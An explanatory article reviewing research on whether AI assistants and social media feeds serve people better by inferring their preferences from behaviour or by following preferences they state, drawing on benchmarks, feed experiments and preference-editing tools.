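### Assistants that know, and assistants that guess

An assistant needs to know what someone wants for the task at hand. Several benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, measure how much worse an assistant does when it has to infer a user's preference than when the user states it.

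Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built one for household robots. A request to "prepare an apple" doesn't say whether to wash the apple, cut it, or leave it on the table by the door. In each of 5,000 simulated cases, the model studies three episodes of a person's behaviour and then receives a vague instruction in a different room. The score counts how many steps would have to be added, removed or replaced to make the model's plan correct, so lower is better. GPT-5.5, which read written logs of the episodes, scored as follows:

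| How GPT-5.5 made its plan | Preferences about where things go (correct plans average 16 steps) | Preferences about order (correct plans average 36 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the episodes | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| By first writing down the preference it inferred | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| With the correct preference supplied | 0.14 | 9.77 |

For preferences about where things go, almost all the errors came from inferring the preference. Ordering tasks were harder throughout, and GPT-5.5 still got nearly ten steps wrong when it was given the person's exact preference, so declaring a preference can't make up for weak planning.

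The person's behaviour was also more informative about the order in which they do things than about where they put them. Without seeing any episodes, GPT-5.5 correctly named 82% of the preferences about where things go, because it could guess from common sense that, for example, milk belongs in the fridge. Seeing the episodes raised this to 92%. For preferences about order, the episodes raised it from 19% to 78%, because common sense is rarely enough to guess whether someone wipes the counter before or after putting the shopping away.

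Chatbots have to find the evidence as well as interpret it. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,936 requests for which the right answer depends on something the user revealed in an apparently unrelated conversation. For example, someone might ask for a workout routine after mentioning their age while chatting about something else. The study measured how often replies from several models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, suited the user.

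| What the model received | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 47% | 43% |
| The request and the user's side of 50 past conversations | 51% | 57% |
| The request and the relevant conversation | 71% | 80% |
| The request and the fact itself, such as the user's age | 95% | 96% |

These are small, fast models, and larger ones may infer more. But the table shows two separate failures. The models often overlooked the relevant conversation when it was mixed in with others, and even when given only that conversation, they often failed to draw the conclusion.

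The same pattern appeared in older models. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer preferences that vary with the situation, such as a researcher who wants classical methods in papers with Dr Chen and computational ones in papers with Dr Park. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten models at this, scored 55.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and invented details. Its replies scored 7.16 out of 10 when it had to infer the preference and 9.63 when it was given it.

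In all three benchmarks, the researchers wrote the preference and then gave the model the correct version. No real person had to put a preference into words, and no one's behaviour contradicted what they said. The gap between the model's results when it is told a preference and when it has to infer one therefore measures what a system loses by guessing. A declaration could recover at most that much, and real declarations would recover less because of the faults that psychologists have found in them.

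A declaration also has to reach the model at the right moment. PrefEval, a 2025 benchmark, includes preferences that the user states outright early in a long conversation. After ten exchanges about other things, most models at the time followed fewer than 10% of these preferences unless reminded. Software can search past conversations for the relevant statement, but it usually looks for text that resembles the request. Okite and colleagues found that this method suits PrefEval, where the relevant conversation resembled the request more than a random one did in 98.7% of cases. On the hardest requests in LUCid, however, a standard search put the right conversation among its top five less than 1% of the time. A declared profile could have the same weakness. If Ana asks for a quick snack, a search for similar text may not find the entry about her blood pressure tablets.

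### Predicting from patterns instead of facts

Most memory systems are designed to recall facts about a person. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tested whether a description of how someone thinks would predict their responses better. It used the autobiographies of 14 historical figures, including Saint Augustine and the nurse Mary Seacole. Software turned half of each book into a "Behavioral Specification" of about 5,000 words, which described how the author tended to judge and react, with entries such as "spiritual integrity over social cost". Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the author would respond to situations in the other half, and five language models scored each prediction from 1 to 5 against what the author had written.

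For the nine authors the model knew least about, the specification alone raised the average score by 0.68 compared with no information. Half the book raised it by 0.91 but was about 25 times as long. Gulaya also added specifications to four commercial memory systems that retrieve facts, and the average score rose for three of them. Between 20% and 36% of answers improved by at least one level. The benefit was greatest on questions that needed interpretation. When the retrieved facts already contained the answer, the specification sometimes made the reply worse.

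Part of the improvement came from the model answering more often. A refusal scored 1 and a wrong prediction about the right person scored 2, so a bad guess could raise the average. The model hedged in 41.2% of its responses when given no information, and in only 0.4% when given the specification and a full list of facts. In another comparison, the correct specification raised scores by 0.35, but a randomly chosen author's specification also raised them by 0.15. Gulaya also developed the software being tested, so an independent trial would be useful.

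The software inferred the specification from what the 14 authors had said about themselves. None of them wrote or approved it, so it is not a declaration. The test was whether it could predict more of what they had said. Like the interviews, the specification may therefore be a better guide to how people describe their lives than to what they do.

### What changes with real users

Many of these tests use invented people, whose preferences are clearer than those of real users. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, repeated three steps of personalisation with 550 real conversations from 50 users. A model first extracted lasting facts about each user. Human judges found problems with an additional 22% of these facts, compared with those from artificial conversations. Over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone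 was learning French because they had asked for one translation. In others, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as the five years of marketing experience in a made-up cover letter.

The next step was to choose which facts were relevant to a new request. Human judges considered about 20% of them relevant, while the models selected between 40% and 60%. A declared profile wouldn't remove this problem, because a system can misuse a true statement as easily as a false one. A user who has written "I am creative" probably doesn't want that to affect how the system defines a chemical term.

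Finally, models wrote replies using only the facts that the human judges had marked as relevant. In 54.6% of cases, the judges rated the personalised reply no better than a generic one. Other language models scored the personalised replies higher than people did, and some raised the score simply because a reply mentioned a fact about the user. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks that use language models as judges, including LUCid, CUPID and Gulaya's. Such benchmarks can check whether a reply fits a preference, but the user may not have wanted it to. The human judges in Zhang and colleagues' study were hired annotators, though, and the users themselves might have valued some of the replies more.

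### What each source adds to the other

A second source of information helps only if it contains something the first one lacks. Suppose that past behaviour correlates with later behaviour at $r_b$, that a statement correlates with it at $r_s$, and that the two sources correlate with each other at $r_{bs}$. The best weighted combination of them then correlates with later behaviour at

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{r_b^2 + r_s^2 - 2\,r_b\,r_s\,r_{bs}}{1 - r_{bs}^2}}$$

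In an invented example, past behaviour has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome being predicted, and the person's statement has a correlation of 0.3. If the two sources correlate with each other at 0.5, their multiple correlation with the outcome, $R$, is 0.6, so the statement adds nothing to past behaviour alone. If the two sources are uncorrelated, $R$ rises to 0.67, although the statement's own correlation with the outcome is still 0.3.

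The experiments fit this pattern. Sanner and colleagues gained nothing by combining a paragraph about someone's tastes with five films that illustrated the same tastes. Park and colleagues gained about three percentage points by combining interviews, which were better on work and background, with survey answers, which were better on attitudes. On LinkedIn, written profiles helped most when members had little recorded behaviour for the profile to repeat.

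Services have far more behaviour than statements to work with. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from over a million social media interactions, of which only about 5% were explicit actions such as likes, comments and follows. The rest were implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. The researchers gave each explicit action twice the weight of an implicit one, and let about 20 explicit actions establish a lasting preference, compared with about 100 implicit ones. They chose these values by trial on their own data, so other services may need different ones. They also report "strong potential" for letting users redirect a feed in ordinary language, which would add statements to a ranking that behaviour had already shaped.

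Another way to combine the sources is to have software draft a description from behaviour and let the person correct it. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model called AlignXplore+ to write such descriptions. Its training examples included only descriptions from which another model could predict the user's later choices. AlignXplore+ averaged 75.10% on nine benchmarks of recommendation and personalised replies, 4.2 percentage points above a larger general-purpose model. Users could read and edit the descriptions, but the benchmarks tested them unedited, so the score doesn't measure the effect of users' corrections.

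Letting people correct an AI's written guesses about them could help. In Xu and colleagues' robot tasks, giving GPT-5.5 the correct preferences in place of its own written guesses about where things should go removed almost all the errors from its plans. A person who read "puts fruit in the fridge" could change it to "puts apples on the table by the door" in a few seconds, even if they had never thought of this as a rule. But they would have to notice the mistake, and most of the shoppers who tasted the wrong jam did not.

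## Are people better off when a system follows what they say they want?

Corrections like these could make a system's predictions more accurate without helping the person. The viewer who asked for only one episode before bed is no better off if the service correctly predicts that she will watch three. Some researchers have therefore made software recommend what people say they want, or what they would like to want, instead of what it predicts they will choose. They have good evidence that people feel better off a few minutes later, but almost none about the effects after a few months.

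### The article people would like to want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared the two targets directly. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, how much they would "ideally" want to, and how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. They then trained models to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles, using only a person's read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42.

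In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave those two answers for the 42 articles. Each then received a recommendation from the remaining ten. Depending on the group, this was the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The two predictions were often the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. The model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, while the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend an article with personal finance tips.

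| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

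The ratings are on a seven-point scale. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it, so the later ratings don't come only from people who were already interested in it.

In the main experiment, software inferred each new reader's ideal from their reactions to other articles. The models had learned from what earlier participants said they would ideally read, but the new readers never stated an ideal. The experiment therefore supports changing what a system optimizes for, but it doesn't show that users have to state that goal themselves.

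The drop in engagement may be larger than 12 percentage points. Participants' only alternative was an article drawn at random from the ten, and 60% of those offered their predicted ideal said they would rather have the random article. They said they were slightly more likely to use the service again, but they had no opportunity to do so. Their willingness to pay was also hypothetical. Hypothetical bias should affect both groups, so the direction of the difference in willingness to pay is more believable than the dollar amounts.

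The benefit was also modest, as neither group's average rating for feeling better off reached 4. It would probably be smaller in an ordinary feed, because Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences. But they expect that a technology company with more data could predict ideal preferences more accurately and produce larger effects.

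A company might not need to know much about each person's ideals. The first 898 participants gave an average ideal rating of 68 out of 100 to the articles that the models chose to match their individual ideals. Giving everybody the article with the highest average ideal rating would have scored 65. Personalisation made more difference to actual preferences, raising the score from 52 to 59. People seem to share many ideals about reading, as they do about romantic partners. The main experiment didn't include a group that all received the same article with a high average ideal rating, so it can't show how much of the benefit depended on each reader's own ideal.

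### What a feed of approved posts leaves out

A feed has to choose many posts at once, and following people's stated preferences can change the mix in ways they didn't ask for. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

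The tweets that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, or 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility towards participants' political opponents and left participants with a lower opinion of those opponents. Overall, participants still wanted to see the ranking's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18.

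Milli and colleagues used the same answers to work out what a timeline based on stated preferences would contain. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Someone who said yes to six tweets and was indifferent to eight would get the six and a random four of the eight. The tweets in these timelines expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than those chosen by Twitter's ranking, and readers reported the same differences in how the tweets made them feel.

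Nobody used these timelines. They were reconstructions from about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of which Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected. They can't show how someone would feel after a week with such a feed, or what a platform would find if it could choose from thousands of posts.

The new timelines also had a drawback. They were less partisan mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer insults aimed at Democrats and about as many aimed at Republicans. Readers' opinions of the two parties did not differ significantly from those they reported after seeing Twitter's own selection.

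*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Twenty Americans aged 18 to 24 each built a news feed from 15 posts. Their feeds mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as a feed sorted by popularity did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. Most participants found their own feed more satisfying than the one sorted by popularity.

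However, Kim and colleagues had selected people whose behaviour and statements disagreed. In a preliminary survey, participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers interviewed only people who had engaged with a low-quality kind of post but given that kind no more than one coin, which excluded four people. The interviews therefore can't show how common this disagreement is, or whether people without it would want a different feed.

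To discourage answers meant to make a good impression, Kim and colleagues asked participants to build the feed for an invented person, such as an undecided 18-year-old called "The Free Thinker", rather than for themselves. One participant included opposing views so that this person would not be "stuck in a preconception". People may recommend a balanced diet of news to someone else without wanting it themselves. They may also prefer a feed because they made it. The feed they compared it with wasn't personalised to anyone.

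Much of the disagreement may come from the different questions people were asked. People who judge one tweet at a time can reject each tweet from the other side without deciding that they want a one-sided feed, while people who arrange a whole feed can see whether it is balanced. Both procedures produce stated preferences, and a system's designers would have to choose which to follow if the results conflicted.

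As a partial solution, Milli and colleagues broke ties in stated preference by choosing tweets without hostility towards political opponents, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced the hostility without adding like-minded content. But the researchers chose that rule, so the improvement wasn't due to stated preferences alone.

People can also choose posts that conflict with their own stated aims. Two of the 20 interviewees wanted trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. A system with good information about sources could have served their aim better by following what they said they wanted in general and ignoring their choices of individual posts.

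### Holding a value and wanting to read about it

General statements about what people value are easier to collect than opinions on every post, and several recent studies use them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave 715 American users of X a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model then identified the values expressed by posts in their feeds.

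Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But X's ranking of those posts had a slight tendency to promote values people cared about less, with a correlation of −0.15 between the values it promoted and their own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

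Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they often replied to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argued with an infuriating post could therefore see more posts like it. The study was observational and didn't test this explanation. Only 149 participants supplied records of their likes, reposts and replies.

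X may already have reduced the problem without asking anyone about their values. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to the study by saying that the ranking no longer favours replies in general. He said that X had instead given predicted replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). If that is right, a platform can narrow the gap between behaviour and values by interpreting behaviour more carefully, for example by treating a reply to a friend as better evidence of interest than a reply to a stranger.

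A feed that doesn't match someone's values isn't necessarily bad for them, either. A nurse may care deeply about looking after others and still want to read jokes after a shift. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), 47 people adjusted how much of each of the 19 values appeared in their feeds. Their settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with their personal values, so setting their feeds from the questionnaire alone would often have failed to match what they wanted to read.

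Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, avoided this problem by asking people directly which values they wanted to see more or less of. Their browser extension offers 78 values, each with a weight $w$ from −1 to 1. A language model gives every post a rating $r$ for each value the user has chosen, with 0 for absent, 1 for weak and 2 for strong. The score of post $i$ is then

$$s_i = \sum_v r_{i,v}\,w_v$$

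Suppose a user sets "Cheerful" to 0.8, "Wisdom" to 0.5 and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" to −1. A very cheerful post with a little wisdom scores 2(0.8) + 1(0.5) = 2.1. An equally cheerful post that is obviously spam, with no wisdom, scores 2(0.8) − 2(1) = −0.4, so it appears lower. The extension sorts about 70 posts at a time that X's ranking has already selected, so it can't add posts that X left out.

Many of the 12 users interviewed said the extension gave them more control over their feeds. One had previously drifted to recommended posts that "can often be a time drain". Ten of the 12 preferred the full set of values to a shorter list. In a larger experiment, 257 people spent ten minutes adjusting and reading their feeds. Kolluri and colleagues recorded which values they picked, but not whether the new feeds left them happier or better informed.

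People may enjoy having control without noticing much difference in the result. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also had participants set their values, then showed them two unlabelled feeds, one ranked by those values and one by X. Participants who had adjusted one value identified the feed ranked by their values 72.6% of the time, and those who had adjusted several did so 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two rankings put posts in almost unrelated orders, so similarity between the feeds doesn't explain the errors. People's sense of control is therefore weak evidence that the system has done what they asked, though a calmer feed could still do them good even if they didn't recognise it as theirs.

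The researchers see a danger in following users' values too closely. Epstein told 404 Media that people could end up in "value echo chambers", though he speculated that many care about seeing diverse content. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the study's senior author, Michael Bernstein, says feeds should help mend disagreements and not show people only what they agree with. Some users may want such a feed, but giving it to others would mean overriding their stated preferences for the sake of society.

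### Better off by whose account?

Khambatta and colleagues asked readers whether an article had made them better off, which makes the argument partly circular because the answer is another stated judgement. A reader who thinks finance tips are worthwhile is likely to name them as an ideal, and to call reading them time well spent, even if he learns nothing. The tips help him only if they are sound and he acts on them. He may not act, since people's behaviour changes much less than their intentions, and a rating taken straight after reading can't show whether he later does.

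The experiment's design answers part of this objection, because participants had never stated an ideal and so had none to stay consistent with when they rated the article. The group that felt better off also reported less enjoyment, so they weren't simply giving polite answers, and people can evidently tell a pleasant article from a worthwhile one.

Which matters more depends on what makes a life go well. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three kinds of theory about this, and the results look different under each. If well-being consists of pleasant experience, the readers who got the paternity scandal did better, at least while reading. If it consists of getting what one wants, the answer depends on whether actual or ideal wants count, which is the point in dispute. The third kind of theory holds that some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they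 want them. To apply a theory of that kind, the researchers would have needed to test what readers learned.

A defender of self-report can reply that any measure of benefit requires an assumption about what is good for people. The two-selves model required one, and so does counting clicks as a benefit. The reader knows how strong the temptation was and whether she regrets giving in to it, so anyone who overrules her judgment should have a good reason.

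This is a strong reason not to ignore what people say, but it doesn't justify relying on a single question. Researchers could also ask about people's moods at random moments, test what they remember, or see whether they keep a setting once they are free to turn it off. The conclusion would depend less on any one theory of well-being if these measures agreed, though someone would still have to decide which counted most if they didn't.

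Asking users the same question for months would raise another difficulty, because a feed can change the person judging it. A seven-week trial in 2023 randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that people who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on several issues. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. If a feed can alter political opinions, it might also alter what people regard as time well spent. A high rating after six months could then mean either that the feed suits the user or that it has changed the user's standards.

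### Months instead of minutes

Longer trials have measured more outcomes, but researchers, rather than users, chose what the feeds should promote. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 American presidential election. A browser extension applied one of the rankings to each person's feeds or, for the control group, left them unchanged. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another added news from credible sources.

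Across the five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being. People's reports of their experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news worsened them most, by 0.068 standard deviations, and showing posts that challenged political stereotypes had nearly as large an effect. Both added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow, which may have displaced posts they valued.

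Nobody asked the trial's participants what they wanted, so the result isn't evidence against following stated preferences. Someone who asks for more news may welcome articles that would annoy a person who never asked. But the result is a reason not to expect reordering posts to improve well-being much. The extension worked only on computers, while most social media use is on phones, so a change to the whole service might have larger effects.

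The new rankings also had little effect on how much people used the platforms. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) likewise found no significant change in reposts or likes in a ten-day experiment that altered how much political hostility 1,256 X users saw. Seeing more hostility made people immediately sadder and angrier.

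A less hostile feed can be more enjoyable. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an eight-week trial with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. One feed reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts. After the election, people using it reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with an engagement-based feed did. This need not contradict the finding that readers enjoyed their ideal articles less, because the changes were different. Replacing a juicy scandal with finance tips takes away something the reader would have enjoyed, which may not be true of removing an insult.

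People may use a platform less without enjoying it less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2023) hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, which led people to consume less content. We can't tell from the amount they consumed whether they found the cleaned-up feeds dull or escaped arguments they had never meant to join.

To test declared preferences over the same length of time, researchers would have to let participants set the feed's target themselves. They could then give half of them a feed that followed their own settings and the other half one that followed a stranger's, without telling them which they had. If both groups were equally pleased after six months, the benefit would have come from being asked rather than from the feed.

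## Can people state enough for a system to act without guessing?

A trial like that could work only if people could write settings a feed could follow. They would have to know what they wanted, put it into words, revise it as their interests changed, and rely on software to apply it to thousands of posts they had never seen. If any of these steps fails, the system has to guess or do nothing.

### Knowing what to ask for

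Someone buying their first hiking boots can tell a shopping assistant their size, budget and favourite colour. They probably can't say how deep they want the lugs (the ridges on the sole that grip the ground), because they don't know that lug depth affects which terrain is safe. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) use this example in *Beyond expert users* to argue that assistants wrongly treat people as experts who already have complete preferences and only need to be asked. Psychologists have found that people construct many preferences while answering questions, so the assistant has to help construct them.

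The CoPref model represents a user as the set of features on which the user has formed a preference so far. The set starts small. A message from the assistant adds a feature only if it gives the user the information they need to form a preference on it, which varies by feature.

| Kind of feature | Example | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search: the user already knows | Price or size | Ask a question |
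| Experience: the user knows on seeing it | A slogan on the front | Show some examples |
| Credence: the user needs technical knowledge | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Explain the difference |

To check that real people differ in this way, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. A blank form would miss these preferences, which people can state with a little help. It is less clear whether the help produced settled preferences, because any written answer counted and people often answer questions on which they have no opinion.

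The researchers then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated shoppers for each of its clothes, film and book catalogues. Each shopper stands for a real customer, and the correct answer is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences formed by that point. The assistant can therefore fail because it doesn't find the item, or because the shopper can't tell that the item is the right one.

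Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. In conversation, none of the five models exceeded 56% on any catalogue, and the best score for books was 20%. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations.

The models asked many questions but rarely explained anything. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of its questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of example items with complete lists of features, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Giving it the shopper's past ratings instead lowered its accuracy to 24%, so data on past behaviour didn't make up for what the shopper had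 not yet learned to say.

CoShop probably exaggerates how much shoppers need teaching. Saracay and colleagues used past purchase statistics to sort the features, so the benchmark treats a book's author as something every reader needs explained. It also fixes each preference in advance, so the assistant can only uncover it. A real customer who saw three boots with shallow lugs might come to want shallow lugs, and nobody could then say what they would have wanted otherwise.

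Other people know what they want but don't say it plainly. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on travel planning with simulated travellers who only hint at their preferences. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight mentions having a packed schedule. The traveller gives a hint when the assistant asks about the right subject, or after several turns without progress. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best of the mid-2025 models at asking, but when it had to recommend a single option for each part of the trip, its questions brought out only 26% of the preferences.

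GPT-4o had the highest score under that rule, 0.33 out of 1. Its score rose to 0.71 when it could offer several options, even though it uncovered only 15% of the preferences, down from 27%. A list of options can evidently make up for some of what a system doesn't know about the user. But the scoring counted the best option on the list, which assumes the traveller would always recognise it, and CoShop's shoppers often failed to. UserBench's travellers are designed to hint at their preferences, so its scores don't apply to someone who writes "direct flights only".

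### Interviews that end in rules

In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues proposed having a language model interview people about their preferences, a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote on their own, and people said the interview took less effort. GATE keeps the transcript and uses it for each later decision.

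*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which turns an interview with the user into a short list of rules that the user can read. The software first looks at sample requests, such as "get me something to drink", and works out how the possible responses differ. Drinks, for example, might differ in temperature and sweetness. It asks about any difference the user hasn't yet settled, stops when the model determines that it has enough information, and writes the rules. If its choices later become unusually inaccurate, it can ask again. It adopts a revised rule only if the new list does at least as well as the old one on recent decisions that the user has already judged.

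Hyk and Saisubramanian tested two methods, CLIPR and GATE, on kitchen requests with 30 people aged 18 to 30, who first answered up to five questions. CLIPR made the preferred choice in 84.0% of cases similar to the samples, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In less familiar cases the two were close, at 87.3% and 85.3%. Both methods were scored against the same fixed profile of preferences, so the figures compare them fairly but don't directly measure how well the choices suited each participant.

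All but one of the 30 people agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences. But some rules in the paper's own example of the method differ from what the person said.

| What the person said | The rule CLIPR wrote | What the rule now covers |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks with a meal should always be cold | Always serve drinks cold | Drinks at any time of day |
| No caffeine after 2 pm | No caffeine after lunch | The time between lunch and 2 pm |

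The rules forbid a hot chocolate at bedtime and an iced coffee at half past one, though the person objected to neither. Both rules are reasonable summaries, and someone skimming the list would probably approve them. The error would become clear only when an expected drink didn't arrive.

A few rules also cover some tasks better than others. On a benchmark for putting away misplaced household objects, CLIPR chose the user's preferred place only 47.8% of the time after asking a simulated user up to ten questions, compared with 28.0% for models with no information about the user. Five or ten answers can cover most of what matters about drinks, but a house contains hundreds of objects, and people may have a separate habit for each.

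### Keeping it up to date

CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same. When they change, users have to update them, and many don't know where to do so. In 2023 Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and found that 44% didn't know it had a "Not interested" button. Of those who did, 83% said they had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. Regular use is probably lower, since people's reports of their online behaviour match the logs poorly.

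Pressing the button may not achieve much either. In 2022 the non-profit Mozilla Foundation published an audit based on 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a video, which sent one of YouTube's own signals or none, depending on the volunteer's group. Compared with sending nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, deleting the video from the viewing history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

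Liu, Wu and Resnick got a much better result for the same button. They created automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly pressed "Not interested", which removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. The accounts had short histories devoted to a single topic, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had years of mixed viewing that a few clicks would hardly change. Mozilla also counted videos similar to the rejected one, rather than recommendations on a chosen topic. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Someone who presses "Not interested" might mean this video, this channel or the entire subject. The platform has to guess which, and judging whether the button worked depends on that guess.

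Users can avoid some of that ambiguity by describing the whole feed themselves. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people do this on Bluesky. A language model turns the description into editable lists of sources and of things to include or limit, then scores each post against them. Fifteen people, 14 of them academics, used the tool for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Annotators who checked a sample of the posts rated 70% relevant and said 7% should have been excluded.

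Participants found it easy to draft a feed but harder to maintain it. Four kept working on their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. Five made small changes and then stopped adjusting their feeds. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or started another. One participant had hoped to save time but would have had to spend it improving the feed. Another said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control", and suggested combining the written description with inference from behaviour.

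Participants enjoyed being able to like a post without worrying about how it would affect their feed. This is an advantage of separating likes from feed control, since many listeners in Cen and colleagues' experiment used likes to steer the algorithm. But Bonsai didn't always make its limits clear. When one participant asked for more people from the local area, the request was clear, but Bonsai had no data about where anyone lived and offered suggestions that were only guesses.

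In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) looked more closely at what happens when a system misunderstands. After a preliminary study with seven people, they had ten people, including two of those seven, try three versions of a feed editor. The simplest had only buttons on each post, such as "rarely show". The second added filters for keywords and authors, requests in ordinary language, and a visible list of what the system had recorded. The third added topic labels on each post, adjustable weights, explanations and a history of changes.

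With the buttons alone, seven of the ten participants saw the system infer the wrong reason for a reaction. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded a dislike of art and design. Keywords let people give a reason, but often failed to capture what they meant. Someone who asked for academic papers got a filter for the word "academic", though few papers are labelled that way. Another participant excluded a dietary term, which emptied the feed. Switching the rule to match by meaning brought the posts back, but this required more inference, because a language model had to judge what each post was about.

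More controls didn't always mean more effort. Four people found one of the simpler versions more demanding than a fuller one, because mistakes were harder to identify and fix. Most noticed mistakes by reading the feed, not by checking the settings. Three knew what was wrong and how to fix it but didn't want to bother. One said they would give up if something they had already rejected appeared about two more times.

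Goyal and colleagues use the term "preference debt" for the cleanup that quick reactions make necessary later. One participant expected to spoil their own feed by pressing buttons and to repair it every couple of days. Seven expected to use the buttons constantly but open the full list of preferences only every week or two. Participants made these predictions after a 75-minute session, and real use may be rarer. Threads avoids some preference debt by letting requests expire, though users who want a lasting change must then keep repeating their request.

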